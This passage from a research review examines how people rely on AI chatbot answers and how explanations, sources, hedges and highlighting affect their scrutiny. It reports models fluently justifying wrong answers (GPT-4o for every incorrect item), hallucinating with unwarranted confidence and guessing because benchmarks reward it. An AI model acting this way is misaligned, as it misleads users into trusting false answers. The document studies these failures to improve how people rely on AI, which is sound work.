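People with a correct AI were much more accurate than people with a faulty one (a Cohen's h of 0.81, comparable to the gap between 30% and 70% correct). Using the AI made people more confident even when its answers were wrong. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right, but a faulty AI still lowered their accuracy. People followed the AI more if they trusted AI more or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

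### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons along with their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading those reasons helps people spot errors. In an experiment in August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was designed to be wrong half the time. The replies included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

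The researchers obtained the explanations by asking GPT-4o why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. GPT-4o produced a justification for all 12 wrong answers.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Had a follow-up question when it was right | Had a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
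| With sources | 73% | 68% | 34% | 47% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 13% | 26% |

Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by about five. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by six points but lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. Far fewer people also had follow-up questions when given an explanation, and the share was the same whether Theta was right or wrong. When given only sources, people had more follow-up questions if Theta was wrong.

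The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and the main experiment had no group without AI. Many people who agreed with a wrong answer would therefore have made the same mistake alone. This also explains why people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones.

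Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. All of the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so any benefit from clicking may not extend to a chatbot that cites bad sources. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite research in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust fell when people checked the references and found them inaccurate.

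Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The reply about Brazil claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with these replies 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong replies whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain part of the difference.

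A short video may make people more alert to contradictions in AI answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested videos of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 604 people, the video that presented LLMs as machines reduced reliance on logically inconsistent answers.

### The cost of checking

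Checking takes effort, and sometimes it isn't worth it. Suppose that an AI is right with probability a, that a check catches and corrects an error with probability d, that avoiding an error is worth B, and that the check costs c in time and effort. Checking then pays only if

(1 − a) × d × B > c.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, and some researchers blamed fixed biases in human thinking. The paper argues instead that the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself.

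They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the studies, was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted the route to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so a person could find the mistake by following the route instead of solving the maze.

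The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the smaller ones, where it saved less work. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same route were harder to check, and people followed more wrong suggestions with them than with the highlighted line. In a version where the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people tried it.

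In one study, people also followed fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. They earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, so checking its answers perfectly was worth an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one. This fits the film experiments, in which money made people consult the AI less.

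A comparison with the mazes suggests why Theta's explanations didn't help people catch errors. A wrong route has to cross a wall somewhere, but a false claim about history or biology can read as smoothly as a true one. The reader has to look the claim up to find the error, which is as much work as it would be without an explanation. In prose, a contradiction is the error most like a route that crosses a wall, because a reader can see it without knowing the subject.

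The formula also implies that a sensible user will check a more accurate model less often and so miss a larger share of its errors. If accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, the expected benefit of each check falls to a tenth of what it was. Checking is still worthwhile where a mistake would do serious harm, as with a drug dose.

Designers can also make the effort harder to avoid through "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they have to think. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 people who saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one design, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

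Overall, these designs reduced but did not eliminate overreliance, compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions.

Attempts to get people to think more about LLM answers have had weaker results. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then asked them to repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as requests for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

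*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in a university course on research methods and statistics, where the AI was meant to ask students Socratic questions. The students did not improve on a standard test of critical thinking, though one semester is a short time to expect improvement. Most often, they used the LLM to confirm what they already thought. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up did not make people more accurate either. None of these projects imposed a delay or required people to answer before seeing the AI's reply, so they don't show that Buçinca and colleagues' designs would fail with a chatbot.

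### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from surveys that ask people whether they check AI answers. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. Such surveys can't measure how many of the unchecked answers were wrong.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Participants described 936 particular tasks they had done with AI instead of their general habits. For each task, they rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on five-point scales and reported whether they had thought critically. They reported thinking critically on 59% of the tasks.

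Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking, so a 59% chance of critical thinking would fall to about 42%. Self-confidence was associated with more critical thinking. The odds were about 1.3 times as high for each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI, and about 1.4 times as high for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output. General trust in AI made no significant difference once the statistical model included these ratings, so critical thinking seems to depend on whether people think the AI can do the particular task.

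Some people said they lacked the knowledge to check an AI answer, and 44 of the 319 people mentioned a lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota wrote that there was little time to think about the results. Others did check, usually because a mistake would have had consequences. A nurse checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. A lawyer looking for relevant laws verified ChatGPT's output because it tended to "make up information to agree with whatever points you are trying to make".

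Lee and colleagues report an association between confidence in AI and less thinking, but they do not claim that the confidence is the cause. Causation could run in several directions, and some of the association may be harmless. A person who asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar of an email may be right to trust it and give the result little thought. The survey did not record whether the AI's output was correct, so it can't distinguish that person from someone who trusts an invented legal case.

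The survey answers also depend on how well people can observe their own thinking. Some participants confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the AI's output. Before the survey, the researchers showed everyone examples of critical thinking with AI, which helped people understand the questions but may have encouraged them to report thinking critically. About 72% of participants were under 35.

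The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes six studies, with 1,341 people, in which Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use. People with higher scores verified information more often and in more varied ways. They also judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. Self-reports are therefore somewhat related to behaviour, but this doesn't show that persuading people to agree with the questionnaire's statements would make them check more.

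Discovering that chatbots make mistakes doesn't always make people more careful. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about half of the ChatGPT users said its errors had not changed their trust in it. Some trusted it less when the stakes were higher. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave 70% to 80% for information that had to be correct. A chatbot doesn't become more accurate when the question is unimportant, so these percentages reflect how much an error mattered to this person rather than how likely it was.

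### When following the AI is the better choice

Reducing overreliance can make decisions worse. Buçinca and colleagues note that people working with an AI usually do better than people working alone but worse than the AI alone. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, an accurate AI reduced the harm from time pressure and added to the benefit of paying people for right answers, and participants who followed it with little thought gained from doing so.

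Whether a remedy helps depends on how often the AI is right. If it lowers overreliance by x percentage points but raises underreliance by y, it improves accuracy only when

(1 − a) × x > a × y.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a design has to reduce overreliance by nine percentage points for every point of underreliance it adds, just to break even. Cognitive forcing could easily fall short of that ratio.

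By the same reasoning, explanations look more helpful. In the experiment with Theta, they increased overreliance by about five points but reduced underreliance by 11, so they would raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time. Sources reduced both overreliance and underreliance. If people agreed with right and wrong answers at the same rates as in that experiment, but the AI was right 90% of the time, they would get 63% of questions right with answers alone, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both, compared with 90% if they followed every answer.

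In practice, the rates would probably change, because people would learn to trust such an accurate AI more. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight.

Accuracy also varies from question to question. A user who follows every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time may still get nearly everything wrong on a subject it handles badly, like the film details. To avoid this, the user needs some sign of which answers are doubtful, but the reply about Monica's car gave a make, model and year without any hint of doubt.

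## Do people question an answer less when it shows no uncertainty?

An uncertainty signal is anything in or beside an answer that shows how likely it is to be wrong, such as a hedge, a percentage or a highlight. The reply about Monica's car had none. Without such a signal, people have to check everything or nothing, and checking nothing may be the sensible choice.

Suppose, for example, that an AI is right 90% of the time, that relying on a wrong answer costs $10, and that a check costs $2 and catches every error. An unchecked answer then costs an average of $1 (10% of $10), so it makes no sense to pay $2 for a check. Now suppose that the AI starts to hedge on 20% of its answers, and that these are right 58% of the time, while the other 80% are right 98% of the time. The AI is no more accurate than before. But an unchecked answer with a hedge costs an average of $4.20, so it is worth checking,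 while one without a hedge costs only $0.20. A user who checks only the hedged answers pays an average of

0.8 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $2 = $0.56.

Out of every 100 answers, this user checks 20 and catches about eight of the ten errors.

An uncertainty signal saves money only if it identifies some answers that are worth checking. Here, a check costs $2 and a missed error costs $10, so checking pays off only when the chance of error is above 20%. Suppose the AI hedged on half of its answers, and these were right 85% of the time while the others were right 95% of the time. The hedges would be informative, but the user would still have no reason to check anything, because even the hedged answers would be wrong only 15% of the time. A label of "90% sure" beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check.

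### What the model knows and what readers can tell

Because LLMs work by predicting words, researchers can measure the probability a model gives its own answer. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely the model was to be right.

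GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an early Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, then judged whether its answers were true so the researchers could measure its confidence. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read the models' ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

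The researchers scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, and people's estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. (The hedges in the invented example would score about 0.86, counting ties as half.)

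They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates of the models' accuracy were further off than the models' internal confidence. With GPT-3.5, people were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too confident in the model. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better. Steyvers described a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" when UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

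The choice of questions explains some of the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions across the full range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants had no way of knowing this. The discrimination gap is better evidence because a person who overrates every answer by the same amount can still rank the answers correctly by how likely they are to be right. Participants ranked them poorly, so the explanations must have left out much of the information in the models' internal confidence.

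In the second set of experiments, 179 other people read explanations that the models had been prompted to write with different levels of confidence and length. Each explanation said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Some were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

People's confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with length. They were more confident after long explanations (64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than after short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident after bare replies of about nine words. The extra words did not help them spot errors, as their estimates scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare replies. The models wrote the long explanations without any instruction about length, so people were most confident at the length they would ordinarily see.

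Those scores were close to chance partly because the researchers had paired each level of wording with both high-confidence and low-confidence answers. To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where it did, and both gaps narrowed. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system with reliable hedges. People who had learned from experience that the hedges were reliable might have paid more attention to them.

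Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They knew too little to improve on the model, even when they could tell that it was unsure. The user in the invented example, however, benefits from hedges because they can get a reliable check for $2.

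Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity immediately after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### How people read an answer without a hedge

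People seem to treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries. For each of 106 questions, participants saw only the beginning of a reply from a fictional AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, and equally often when it began with a plain statement such as "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

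The gap between hedged and plain replies would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because participants had only the opening words to go on and saying they would look something up took no effort. But these features of the study can't easily explain why plain statements worked as well as explicit claims of certainty.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and more realistic test, run in September 2023, before the experiment with Theta. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory, and let them use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and made only small changes. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

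One AI group saw replies without hedges. In the other two AI groups, half of the replies began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The table shows estimates from their statistical models.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Followed wrong answers without a hedge | Followed wrong answers with a hedge |
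|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 67% | not shown |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 56% | 48% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 67% | 52% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 35% made the same mistakes alone | not shown |

People who saw wrong AI answers without hedges gave those wrong answers about twice as often as people without AI did. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects overall that were not statistically significant. Neither kind of hedge eliminated overreliance.

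The evidence is mixed for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the first-person wording works better. Neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly between the two hedged groups. Within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement with the answers that carried it by 14 percentage points, compared with six for the first-person hedge.

One explanation is that the first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system. People who saw these hedges followed fewer wrong answers even when the answers had no hedge (56%, compared with 67% in the group that never saw one), and expressed less desire to use the system. The impersonal hedges seem to have made people cautious only about the answers that contained them. But the figures for wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm this.

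Hedges also led some people to look for other evidence. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the internet themselves when the answer contained a hedge, compared with 23% when it did not. In the impersonal group, people spent 2.2 minutes on hedged answers, compared with 1.8 minutes on answers without a hedge. One participant said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." But recorded clicks on the AI's own links did not differ significantly between the groups.

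Having an AI answer affected how much people searched far more than hedging the answer did. In the group without AI, 93% reported searching the internet, compared with 19% in the group that saw answers without hedges. People with AI may have needed to search less because its answers came with links, but they also got fewer questions right than the people who searched for themselves.

Randomly placed hedges improved people's accuracy because this AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people doubt it helped. The impersonal hedge reduced the share of wrong answers people followed by about 15 percentage points but increased the share of right answers they rejected by about 12. At those rates, random hedges would lower accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 57% of the time. For the first-person hedge, the threshold is about 74%. To improve accuracy, an AI that is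 right 90% of the time would therefore have to hedge mostly on its wrong answers.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

Participants in these experiments were paid to answer a researcher's questions. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people typed after reading answers to their own questions. They analysed 489,283 exchanges, each made up of an answer and the user's next message. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The conversations end in 2025, so they don't include the models in use by December 2026.

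In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model labelled each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

These percentages don't show how often people verify what a chatbot tells them. The last answer in a conversation has no reply, so it is missing from the data, though it may be the one the person acted on. The labels also count people as accepting an answer if they checked it elsewhere and then carried on with the conversation.

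People questioned answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. Biswas and Lin found that the odds of checking an answer rather than accepting it were 1.10 times as high when it expressed uncertainty, and the odds of challenging it rather than accepting it were 1.04 times as high. If people normally question 28.7% of answers, these figures imply an increase of only one or two percentage points.

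The pattern differed in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where uncertainty language was associated with more checking (1.08) but less challenging (0.86). Perhaps people have less to object to when a fix fails if the chatbot said only that it might work.

Biswas and Lin's study covers far more people than the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about cause and effect. Kim and colleagues randomly chose which answers to hedge. In real conversations, a hard question may lead the model to hedge and the user to ask for more support, even if the user ignores the hedge. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic and purpose of the first message, the length of the answer, the model and the position in the conversation, but they couldn't measure how hard each question was or how much the user already knew.

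Other features of the answers give reason to suspect that something like this was happening. Appeals to authority, disclaimers, partial refusals and suggestions to check the answer were all associated with more checking and more challenging. So were links, in a version of the analysis with less detailed adjustments for the model. Their ratios were 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging, much higher than those for uncertainty language. It seems unlikely that giving people a source would make them challenge answers that much more. Links may be more common on disputed subjects, or after a user has already asked for evidence.

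The effect of a hedge could also be larger than these ratios suggest. Biswas and Lin detected uncertainty by matching words and phrases, which can't distinguish a serious warning from a routine one. Their list matched 62% of Grok's answers, and a signal that common does little to single out the doubtful ones. In the medical experiment, hedges led some people to search the internet, and the conversation logs would not have recorded such a search.

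The features of an answer poorly predicted how the user would reply. Predictions based on these features scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation scored 0.59, which is still low. Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. These conversations were more common among requests for technical help (14%) than among requests for writing help (5%).

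Chatbots often mentioned evidence without making it easy to check. Based on word matching, 31.9% of answers mentioned research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. About a third of the matches checked in a small audit were mistaken, which would put appeals to authority closer to 21% of answers, or about 16 for every answer with a web address. Some links were probably also lost when people exported the conversations. In Perplexity's records, about 40% of the answers with citation-like language had no surviving source.

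An appeal to authority with no source is the opposite of an uncertainty signal. It gives the reader a reason to believe the answer without making the answer any easier to check.

### Why models sound certain

Missing information inside the model only partly explains why its stated confidence can be wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool can read a well-calibrated estimate of a model's accuracy from its internal activity, even when nobody has asked about confidence. The model's stated confidence also has a recognisable internal pattern, but the two patterns are almost unrelated. A model can therefore contain a good estimate of its chance of being right and still express a different level of confidence.

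In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain why models give wrong answers instead of admitting that they don't know. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model can learn spelling and grammar from recurring patterns, but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday that way. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model's error rate on such facts after this stage will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is true even if the text has no mistakes and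 includes many examples of people saying "I don't know".

Later training can reduce these errors, but developers usually judge the result by tests that reward guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 50 out of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model guesses and gets about 60 right and 40 wrong. The other responds "I don't know" to the 50 it can't reliably answer, and gets 50 right and none wrong. On a test that counts only right answers, the guessing model scores about 60 and the other scores 50. If the test subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score about 20 and the other would still score 50.

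Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same four researchers, shows the problem in newer models. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, they then had the model answer each question twice, compare its answers and give no answer if they were inconsistent. The percentages below follow from the published scores.

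| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard lowered GPT-5's share of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its share of right answers by seven. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would conclude that the safeguard had made every model worse.

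Telling the models about the cost of errors helped only partly. A penalty of L points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for declining, makes it worth answering only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L ÷ (1 + L).

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With a penalty of nine, it should be more than 90% likely. The researchers stated these rules in the prompts. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four finished with negative scores at both levels, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

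These results show that common tests reward guessing and that models guess too much, but not how much of the guessing the tests cause. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without being told about any penalty, so a developer can evidently release a model that often declines. The tests also concern whether a model answers, not how confident it sounds when it does. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that written reasoning made neutral answers rarer, so it doesn't necessarily add doubt.

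Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it generates the words that best fit that answer, which tend to support it. They have not tested this, but it would explain why GPT-4o could justify all of Theta's wrong answers. They compare this tendency to how people overrate an option after choosing it.

Human raters probably also influence tone. Zhou and colleagues studied models from 2023 and earlier, comparing versions from before and after training on human ratings. The models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before this training, and did the reverse afterward. When the researchers didn't ask for confidence, only about 5% of the answers in their tests contained hedges or expressions of certainty. When they did ask, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

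Raters preferred plain statements to both hedges and explicit claims of certainty. In the collections of ratings that Zhou and colleagues examined, both were slightly more common in the answers people rejected than in those they chose (5.0% against 4.5% for hedges, 2.9% against 2.7% for expressions of certainty). One reward model, a scoring system that developers fit to such ratings, gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training on these scores would favour the plain style that Marvin's users took for certainty.

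The ratings alone don't prove that people dislike hedges, because raters may have been rejecting errors if hedged answers are more often wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) isolates the effect of hedging by adding an expression of uncertainty to an answer and changing nothing else. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced this penalty by adjusting the models' internal activity. Afterwards, the models generally scored hedged answers higher than before, by an amount that depended on the models' actual uncertainty.

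## Which signals of uncertainty help, and which backfire?

A developer can signal a model's uncertainty by hedging in the text, colouring doubtful figures, showing a percentage or putting a warning under the chat box. In experiments, one of these designs roughly doubled the share of people who avoided an AI's error, while another led people to check less than they did with no signal.

### Colouring doubtful figures

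The uncertainty signal that most clearly helped was a colour scheme that Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested on people comparing cars. Their first experiment, which had no uncertainty signals, showed why people might need them. In spring 2023, 90 Americans imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs, looking for the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences.

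GPT-3.5 was usually right in the first four tasks. In the fifth, it tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which reversed the comparison.

| | Conventional search | GPT-3.5 search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, 4Runner task | 93% | 47% |
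| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the 4Runner task, all 51 people with the GPT-3.5 tool ended up with the answer it gave them, which was right for 24 (47%) and wrong for 27. Nobody who got a wrong answer went back to ask about a particular vehicle or measurement. Most of those misled by a single query had pasted in the whole question, while the 11 people who split it into four or more queries all got accurate replies. The GPT-3.5 group and the other group rated their results equally reliable. The researchers picked the 4Runner because the model got it wrong, so the 47% reflects how people do when such a tool errs and can't be used to estimate how often it errs.

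In the second experiment, 120 people did three similar tasks with GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability it assigned to each token (a word, part of a word or part of a number) as it wrote. One group saw measurements coloured red if this probability was 50% or less. A second group also saw the remaining measurements coloured green, and a third saw plain text.

On the task where GPT-3 tended to err, 26% of people with plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw red and green. The colours worked by getting people to ask again, and most of the extra checking happened where it was needed. Among people with colours who began by asking for the whole comparison at once, five of 24 followed up on the second task, where the tool was mostly right, and 15 of 31 on the third, where it was mostly wrong. With plain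 text, only two of 19 such people followed up on either task. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly between the groups.

These conditions were close to ideal. The researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so red usually meant a real problem, and asking the same tool again usually fixed it. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong vehicle. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake when asked again, perhaps with more confidence.

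Highlighting did less well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, read advice generated by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad examples came up about equally often.

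One group saw plain advice. A second saw it with improbable words in red or pink, a third saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a fourth read an argument with no stated answer. The table shows the LSAT results for cases where the AI's answer differed from the person's.

| Version of the advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong |
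|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Improbable words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |

With highlighting, people rejected wrong answers more often (by 18 percentage points) but also accepted right answers less often (by 14 points), though the second change was not statistically significant. At those rates, highlighting improves decisions only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. Highlighting also lowered how accurate and helpful people rated the advice. Their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the AI than when they had decided correctly.

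The difference in the kind of text probably explains much of the contrast with the SUV results. A car's cargo space is a single number, so a low probability on that number suggests uncertainty about the fact. In an argument, a word can have a low probability just because several other words would have worked equally well. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a related programming result, in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit helped more than highlighting code to which the model had assigned a low probability.

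### Single words, steps or whole answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared uncertainty signals at three levels of detail. They gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could click links in the answers or search Google before deciding.

There were four groups of 48. The first saw no signal. The second saw each word shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probabilities. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw a single bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer.

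| Signal | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Link clicks per question | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.56 | 4.25 | 66% |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | no significant change | 4.16 | 65% |
| Steps in the argument | 82% | 52% | 0.32 | 3.96 | 65% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | no significant change | 4.09 | 62% |

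Shading single words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading didn't make people any better at spotting errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it reassured people about the unshaded parts of the answer. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, and others called it "visual noise".

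People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less. Their link clicks fell by more than 40%, and their web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25 per question. They also reported relying on the AI more often, but they agreed with it no more than people who saw no signal. They were also less sure of their own answers. The single bar also made people less sure of their answers, but it did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked it. None of the signals significantly changed accuracy.

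The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The shading came from token probabilities, while the diagram and the bar used percentages from the model's written output. The diagram also set out arguments, which makes it partly an explanation, and Kim and colleagues found that explanations left people with fewer follow-up questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about these designs than about detail in general. The researchers also left the model's overconfidence largely uncorrected because they wanted signals like those a current system might show. Better estimates might have had better effects.

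### How a signal can replace checking

A user checks an answer partly to find out how likely it is to be wrong, and an uncertainty signal seems to provide that information already. In the earlier example, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 20%, so a user who sees "95% sure" has no reason to check. Skipping the check is sensible if 95% of such answers are right but a mistake if only 75% are, and she can't tell from the screen which is true.

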